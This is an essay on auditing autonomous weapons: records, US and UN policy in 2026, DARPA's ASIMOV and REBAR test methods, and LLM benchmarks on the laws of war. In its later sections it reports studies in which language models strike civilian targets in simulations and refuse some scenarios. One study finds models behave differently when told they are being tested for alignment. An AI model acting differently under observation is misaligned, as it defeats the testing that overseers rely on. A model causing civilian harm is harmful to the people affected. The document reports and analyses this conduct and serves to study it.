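The Pentagon adopted its five AI principles in February 2020. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", and requires data sources and design documents to be open to audit. These requirements concern how people built the system. An auditor with good records of the radar network could have noticed that its training and test pictures shared the same backgrounds, without examining the network's weights. But the records would not have shown why the network classified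 a particular vehicle as a launcher.

NATO's 30 members adopted a similar set of principles with the alliance's first AI strategy in 2021. The corresponding principle, headed "explainability and traceability", requires AI applications to be understandable and transparent to an appropriate degree, partly through reviews and through checks by NATO or its members. The heading goes further than the American one because an explanation usually accounts for a particular output. The text doesn't specify who has to understand the system or whether a general grasp of how it works is enough. The principles are also political commitments rather than law.

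The American directive leaves it to several offices to turn the Pentagon's principles into "concrete, testable requirements". Until they do, two honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same drone.

Full transparency could also help an enemy avoid or fool a drone. That is a reason to keep secrets from the enemy, but an army's own lawyers could still review the drone's decisions. Secrecy and transparency are harder to reconcile after a strike, when a court or the victims' families may ask for records that would also help the enemy deceive the next drone.

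### What a useful record contains

The directive and the two sets of principles don't list what a weapon should record. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant facts about the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators would need it to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident. Later, the small Bristol robot that had walked into someone's path to protect them kept this kind of record.

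For the drone that finds a truck near a hospital, an investigator would want at least the following:

| Question | What the drone should store |
|---|---|
| What could it detect? | Images and other sensor data, with times and positions |
| What did the software make of them? | Each label and its certainty, including the labels that came second and third |
| Which program made the choice? | The exact version of the network, the rules and the thresholds |
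| What else could it have done? | The other weapons, release points and delays it considered, and why it rejected them |
| What did people know and do? | The contents of the operator's screen, and every command |

The first and third rows matter most if nobody can read the network. With the images and the network version the drone used, investigators can rerun the decision, then paint out the hospital or swap the truck for another and see whether the drone would still have fired. They would learn something about the cause without understanding the weights. If the army has retrained the network and deleted the old version, they can't do this, even if every image survives.

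The record also has to outlast the weapon. Unlike an airliner's recorder, which is built to survive a crash, a recorder on a drone that flies a warhead into its target would be destroyed. The drone would have to transmit its record before impact, when the enemy may be jamming its radio. Video needs far more bandwidth than a list of rules, so a short decision trace like those from Arkin's governor might get through when video could not.

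The IEEE, an international association of engineers, has tried to make transparency measurable. Its standard IEEE 7001 (2021) grades autonomous systems from 0 to 5, with separate scales for groups such as users, accident investigators and safety certifiers. For users, the lowest passing grade requires little more than documentation. At higher grades, users can ask the machine why it just did something or what it would do in another situation. An army could write a grade into a contract and check whether the supplier had met it, which is hard to do with a requirement such as "appropriately transparent". But the standard is voluntary, and whoever specifies the system chooses the grade. Testers would also have to check whether the machine's answers were true.

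### Washington in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets without announcing the change. NDTV, carrying a Bloomberg report, quoted a new chapter that describes current practice as one "in which a human initiates actions" and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Monitoring of this kind means watching what the AI does, which a person can do without knowing its reasons. According to the chapter, the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it says "unambiguous ethical guidelines" are needed but provides none. The document is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018.

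Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could prevent mistakes, for example by comparing each target with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that American forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school, apparently the one in Minab, because data that was reportedly outdated labelled it a military facility. A readable rule using the same data wouldn't have prevented the strike, but a target record that showed each source's date might have.

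On June 5 President Trump signed the national security memorandum NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked whether that was enough time to analyze the risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. One of his worries was that enemies might cause accidents by manipulating weapons the military had fielded in haste. Horowitz, who had since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusted the military to put reliability first. He may be right, but a weapon can be reliable even if inspectors cannot tell how it makes decisions.

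The 90 days ended on September 3. The Pentagon had not released the new directive by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. No public version appears to have followed, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the clause on explainable technology will survive. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't contain the official's phrase. A commander could exercise that judgment before launch by choosing the area and the type of target.

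The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a more specific rule on records in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on June 10. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft would require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic". Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The draft would also write the directive's reviews into law, so a future secretary of defense couldn't abolish them by signing a new directive.

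"Logic" is the most promising word in American policy for anyone who wants weapons' decisions to be readable, but it is ambiguous. For Arkin's governor, the logic of a shot would be the facts and rules that permitted it. The manufacturer of the neural-network drone could store the inputs and weights and argue that these are the complete logic because they fully determine the output. A lawyer could reply that keeping a record serves no purpose if nobody can follow it. Congress could prevent this dispute by defining the word, for instance to require a record from which a trained officer could work out why the weapon chose the target.

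Enforcement would depend largely on the Pentagon's operational test office, which would have to check that the weapons work as expected. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The draft still had to pass Congress after the committee approved it, and in the summer Liang considered its passage uncertain. The House Armed Services Committee had approved a less detailed version on June 5. That version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating the directive, but would give it more discretion. If the two chambers agree on wording close to the House version, the requirement to record logic could disappear.

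A narrower rule, in effect since September 8, requires teams that use AI to write or test military software to record the models, versions and main datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must also approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical functions. An investigator could use these records to find out which model wrote part of the drone's software, but not why the drone fired.

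### Prediction and explanation in the UN text

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has made the most direct international proposal on explanation. In 2021 it recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It argues that existing law requires attackers to direct their attacks at military targets and limit the effects, and that a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will hit can't do either. In November 2026 the ICRC contrasted these weapons with a bullet, which flies along a predictable path, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

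The ban would apply to a weapon's effects rather than to how it makes decisions. If thorough tests established that the unreadable drone attacks only rocket launchers in open desert, its users could predict and explain its effects there without knowing how the network recognises a launcher. They couldn't do so in a town where nobody had tested it. The proposal would therefore restrict where an army may use an unreadable weapon more than how engineers build one.

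In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the others to objects that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. This would exclude a house, which becomes a military objective only through the enemy's use of it. These limits would make explanations less important, because a commander can check a list of permitted targets even if the network that recognises them is unreadable.

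The UN's Group of Governmental Experts, which negotiates under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted a milder version of the idea in its drafts. Its December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Under the draft, states should also run realistic simulations, provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", and ensure that machine learning doesn't significantly change a mission's parameters without human intervention. These are mostly demands for predictable behaviour, and the draft doesn't contain the words "explainability" or "traceability".

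Delegates evidently added references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability to the expert group's report in 2026, then removed them. In June, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for all four qualities in all military AI. The group's chair later told a United Nations meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on September 4. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the references had been removed by then and blames Russia and the United States, among others. IANS, relaying the Washington Post, reports that the two delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors on the last day and also deleted a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

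The final report also no longer refers to the design and development of these weapons. This deletion may matter just as much for inspection, because long before a commander decides where to use a drone, its makers have decided whether anyone will be able to interpret its decisions.

The report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that can't comply. Governments disagree about how much control this means. In 2025 Austria and Belgium preferred the stronger word "meaningful", while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed even the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. In a statement transcribed by the United Nations, Türkiye said that the final report's references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and don't require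 constant direct control of a weapon.

### The Geneva conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to agree on a treaty within a year, and about 100 countries supported binding rules. The existing treaty has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the conference agreed on November 21, after talks through the last night, to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The accord may contain no legal obligations.

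Russia led the opposition to the proposed binding rules. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules, though diplomats credited the American delegation with looking for a statement everyone could accept. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying the Guardian, adds South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany to the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also describes European and NATO states, as well as China and Iran, as supporting a new protocol or being open to one, though being open to a protocol evidently didn't mean accepting a binding one.

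Opponents of a new treaty argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient. Supporters replied that these weapons create new problems and that armies are already using them. The opponents have a point about the basic prohibitions, since attacking civilians is illegal with any weapon. But the laws of war contain no specific duty to record or explain how a machine chose its target, so a new treaty could add one.

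The two sides also disagreed about how long negotiations should take. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that the United States proposed taking five years to agree on a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected this, pointing out that states can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months. They could negotiate outside the convention, where Russia would have no veto, as governments did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, its rules on records would not apply to many of the weapons for which they matter most.

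### Would any rule exclude the unreadable drone?

None of these rules would clearly bar the well-tested but inscrutable drone from service. Among those in force, the American clause on explainable technology comes closest. A strict reviewer could use it to reject the drone, but a lenient one could approve it after the engineers explained how they trained the network. The Senate's requirement to record logic could be stronger if it became law and "logic" meant something a person can follow. The other texts mostly require testing, documentation or human judgement.

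A rule that actually required readable decisions would have to specify who must understand them and how to test that understanding. It could, for example, require military lawyers who did not help build the weapon to study the records of 100 trial attacks and explain why the weapon chose or rejected each target. Testers would then change one fact in each case, and the lawyers would have to predict the new result. Arkin's governor might pass, because its rules are short and the facts it receives are plain assertions. The network that supplies those facts would probably fail, so governments would have to exempt target recognition from the rule or give up most of the autonomous weapons they are now developing.

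## Testing conduct when the decision cannot be read, 2024–2026

An army can put a weapon through many test scenes and count how often it does something unlawful, even if nobody can tell why the weapon's network picks one truck and not another. A driving examiner similarly watches a learner drive without asking how the learner's brain recognises a red light. The method requires many scenes, someone to decide what counts as a failure, and good reason to think the scenes resemble the war.

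### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a drone attacks unlawfully in a fraction *p* of encounters. The chance that it gets through *n* independent encounters without doing so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a drone that fails once in 1,000 encounters, a run of 3,000 gives:

```
0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05
```

A drone that fails in 0.1 percent of runs has only about a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. Testers who see 3,000 clean runs can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. After *n* clean runs, the limit is approximately 3/*n*, so 100 clean runs put the rate below 3 percent, and a limit of one in 100,000 requires 300,000. If the drone fails once, testers need about 4,700 runs to reach the 0.1 percent limit.

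Even that limit may be too loose for a long war, because an army that made 13,000 attacks with such a drone could expect up to 13 unlawful ones.

The limit also applies only to the mix of scenes in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 scenes include a hospital, a test with no failures shows only that the failure rate near hospitals is below about 10 percent. Three thousand versions of one street in different weather may reveal little about the next street, just as the radar network that recognised vehicles on sandstone did badly in towns. Enemies also don't pick scenes at random, and if they find one that fools the drone, they can stage it repeatedly.

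### DARPA's scale for ethics

In January 2024 DARPA invited proposals for measuring the ethics of autonomous weapons. The call, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asked for benchmarks of how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a weapon is to act in it. DARPA took as its model the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how mature an invention is. The program does not build weapons. DARPA planned it in two one-year phases.

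DARPA (2024) named seven contractors in December 2024: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. Saab leads its team with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Arizona State University works with the University of New South Wales, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

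Each team breaks the Pentagon's five AI principles down into things a simulator can record. DARPA's suggestions include whether the weapon complied with the no-strike list, its estimate of collateral damage, whether it could break off the attack, and whether it had an alternative. Arkin's governor accepted a bomb that might kill the people in a taxi without checking for an alternative weapon.

DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks. By the end of the second phase, a benchmark should be able to score 95 percent of the cases put to it, and 95 percent of slightly varied versions of a case should receive the correct level. The law does not specify the correct level, so people have to decide it. A separate group advises on ethical, legal and societal implications, helps to define the test conditions, and reviews how the tested programs behave. DARPA promised to review the group's input but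 did not promise to follow it.

The "military operational values" in the programme's name are the principles, standards or qualities "considered important" that guide military personnel. They include the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent a key facet. Arkin's governor puts its written prohibitions above the mission's orders and can block a shot, whereas a buyer would learn from an ASIMOV score only how a weapon tends to behave. The score's advantage is that testers can apply it to a learned controller that contains no written rules.

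Evaluators still need some access to the controller's workings. DARPA's ASIMOV programme requires the software it tests to be at least partly open, with "test ports" that let evaluators see intermediate steps. Without these, evaluators could not tell whether a drone held fire because it detected an ambulance or because it failed to detect the target truck.

DARPA's web page for the ASIMOV programme listed no results in January 2026. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test since then. The paper doesn't mention ASIMOV, but DARPA funded it, several authors work at Kitware, and it uses the same principles, readiness levels and test ports as ASIMOV, so it almost certainly came out of the programme.

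### A drone that overlooked bystanders

In REBAR, a tester describes a scene in ordinary English, giving ranges such as one or two vehicles 20 to 40 metres away. A language model turns the description into simulator instructions, and other software produces up to tens of thousands of variations, for example with more rain or more bystanders.

A table rates each condition of a scene for difficulty on a scale up to 100. The scene as a whole is only as difficult as its easiest condition, so a drone can't earn a high score for flying in thick fog if everything else was easy. If the drone passes a check, it scores roughly the difficulty of that check. If it fails, it gets no score for the check, and a separate figure called confidence goes down. The score for a group of checks is the lowest among those it *passed*. Diller and colleagues give an example along these lines:

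| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Check with difficulty 30 | Pass | Fail |
| Check with difficulty 50 | Pass | Pass |
| Check with difficulty 80 | Pass | Pass |
| Readiness score | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence | 100% | 67% |

Failing the easiest check raised the drone's readiness score from 30 to 50. A buyer who looks at both figures will notice the problem, but one who sees only the readiness score will think the drone did better in the second run.

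Diller and colleagues tested the system on a simulated quadcopter that searches an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marks what it finds. They ran it in 215 configurations. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually accomplished its mission, but it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in scenes with a low difficulty rating. Some of those scenes may have been hard in one respect, since the rating depends on the easiest condition. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy the system where bystanders are likely.

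This finding is useful because the drone would have passed a test of recognition alone. But a reader could probably have predicted it without a simulator, since none of the drone's listed conditions for engaging a target concerned bystanders. The conditions were a confident detection, views from several angles, and a consistent label from one frame to the next. For a controller with no such list, a test may be the only way to find the omission.

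### Simulated streets and chosen weights

One objection is that a simulation can't stand in for war. DARPA accepts that synthetic data can't fully reproduce what real sensors detect, and allowed for field data in the second phase. It also says ASIMOV is meant to measure how a weapon reasons about a hard situation, not how well it recognises objects. REBAR can replace the drone's vision with perfect information, which helps testers identify which part caused a failure. But flawless reasoning won't protect civilians whom a network has labelled as combatants, so a score obtained with perfect information is better read as an estimate of how the weapon would behave if its perception never failed.

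Another objection is that a score can be reported without showing who chose the values behind it. In REBAR, users can adjust the difficulty tables. If an army raises the difficulty rating for moderately crowded streets, the same drone will score higher on the same streets.

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes using simulations to set the weights of different ethical measures, with more weight for measures that help to distinguish between situations. In the paper's example, if casualties are high in every scenario, they vary little and should receive less weight. That makes sense for ranking the options, but a commander who learned that every option would kill many people might reject them all.

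One of their formulas also seems to work backwards. They write that a measure shouldn't get a high weight if it varies by a similar amount for every course of action. But the formula bases the weight on entropy, which is highest when the variation is the same for every action. With two invented measures, it gives:

| Measure | Variance, action A | Variance, action B | Entropy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
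| Financial cost | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 68% |
| Civilian harm | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 32% |

By their own reasoning, civilian harm should have the higher weight here. An officer who received only the final ranking could not notice this.

Akay and colleagues answer the worry about hidden values by saying that people approve the measures beforehand and choose among the best options afterwards. A person makes the final decision, but the weights have already influenced which options that person sees. A better defence of scoring is that it uses written tables and formulas, which critics can check for faults like these if the testers publish them. DARPA says that ASIMOV's work will be public and that it intends the tools to be open to everyone.

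### Language models in the Iran war

While DARPA was funding ways to test autonomous weapons, the US military was already using language models to help people choose targets. The main system, Maven Smart System from the data company Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times as many as was possible before Maven. By April 9 the total had passed 13,000, according to US Central Command figures cited by Vision of Humanity.

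Maven incorporated Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. The Decoder, summarising the Washington Post and the Guardian, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. This legal assessment resembles the function of an ethical governor, but a governor can block a shot, while the system described in these reports gave advice.

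On this evidence, Maven was a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, but the difference matters less if an officer approves every suggestion without examining it. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though the time spent on each could differ because many officers work at once and planners may have studied some of the targets long before the war. Still, unless the number of staff also grew tenfold, people had less time for each target than before. Whether their checks got worse depends on whether Maven reduced the time they spent on paperwork or the thought they gave to each target.

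Democrats in Congress asked the Pentagon what part AI had played in the strike on the Iranian school, according to press coverage cited in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026).

### Trying the models on the laws of war

Language models usually refuse requests that are obviously illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 requests that plainly violated the laws of war, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent, and the best refused over 98 percent.

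The models did much worse when nobody pointed out the crime. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three models in 90 simulated crises. In each one, copies of the same model played six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the strikes were on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

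| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per run |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

Each model had 30 runs, so the figures imply about five civilian strikes per failed run, whichever model was used. Because the failures were clustered, treating each of the 252 possible actions in a run as an independent trial would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. The harm per strike also grew during the crises. Using casualty figures based on past attacks, Drinkall calculated that the average strike on a civilian or dual-use target would kill or injure 16.5 civilians in the early turns and 27.7 in the late ones.

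Much stronger models have since replaced all three. Every strike on the menu was also labeled, so a one-line rule could have prevented the worst failures by removing the hospital from the list. Such a rule would not have addressed attacks on railway stations and power plants, which have both civilian and military uses. The models attacked these about 15 to 17 times per run, and whether such an attack is lawful depends on the circumstances.

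Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested newer models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Military lawyers wrote checklists for the legal issues in the scenarios, such as human shields or a military target beside a protected site. The models had to recommend a course of action, and three language models marked the answers against the checklists. The share of legal constraints that each model respected, and the share of scenarios it refused to discuss, included:

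| Model | Constraints respected | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (small enough for a laptop) | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The most common violation was disproportionate force, at 38 percent of the total, followed by attacks on protected sites, at 27 percent. Most violations were of constraints the models had failed to identify. A drone that loses its radio link may have to rely on a small model. When the researchers compressed one such model, Llama-3.2-3B, to run faster, the share of constraints it satisfied fell to 7.5 percent, and it still took an average of 17 seconds per decision.

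Refusing to answer did not indicate that a model understood the law. Every commercial model refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, though the violence was similar.

The three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also being tested, so each helped grade its own answers. Li and colleagues reply that the judges only applied the lawyers' checklists and that a majority vote settled each legal question. These measures limit the bias but don't remove it, and it would have been easy to use judges that weren't being tested. The benchmark is also too small to certify any model. If each scenario counts as one independent test, a model that passed all 136 could still fail about 2 percent of the time.

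### When a model knows it is a test

Language models can behave better when they are being tested than in ordinary use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios combined high or low levels of five factors, including the probability of success and the number of civilian victims. Each model rated every scenario ten times as written and ten times with one sentence added: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

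The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and ratings fell for all 20 models. The probability of success had been the most important factor for 17 models, but with the added sentence, civilian victims became the most important for 12. This happened mainly because the probability of success had less effect on the ratings. There was no clear increase in the effect of civilian victims.

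The experiment concerned starting wars, so it doesn't measure how much the same sentence would change a choice of targets. It also doesn't prove that the models were trying to deceive anyone, since the sentence mentions human values and some models may have treated it as a hint about what to consider. Neither explanation should reassure a commander much, because real orders won't contain the sentence.

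Chupilkin recommends that testers compare obvious tests with less obvious ones and report how the answers change as well as the average. Testers could go further by replaying records of real missions in the format the model receives in use. A small drone's controller doesn't process English text, so the wording of a test won't affect it, but it may still behave differently if simulated images look unlike real ones.

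### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and in September insisted on having it for "all lawful uses", according to a court petition by Anthropic described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The armed forces continued to use it in Iran. Responsible Statecraft reported that they would keep it until they found a replacement.

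Anthropic argued that AI models were not reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon answered that private companies should not be able to constrain military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). The Justice Department added that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the military unsure how it could use Claude and might disable systems during operations. The WARBENCH results offer some support to both Anthropic's worry that a model would attack when it shouldn't and the government's worry that it would stop when needed, since the Claude model broke 8 percent of the legal constraints and refused 8 percent of the scenarios.

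The Pentagon's best argument that it should decide is that an elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters for how it fights. But declining to supply a product for one purpose is different from commanding an army. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits in California, said the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Her point answers the argument well as long as the military can find another supplier in time.

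Lin temporarily blocked one of the designations in March. In August she ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the court saw the government's continued close work with the supposed threat as a major weakness in its case.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the military considered necessary. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on the company's actions, not its motives. The ruling lets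 the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems.

The cases were about free speech and procurement law, and neither court decided whether a language model is reliable enough to choose whom to kill. But Katsas's concern is a version of the inspection problem from the customer's side. The Pentagon can't read a network's weights to find out whether its maker has trained it to refuse certain orders. It can test for refusals, but a few thousand successful runs won't rule out a refusal that is rare or appears only in untested circumstances.

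Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to reconsider the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.
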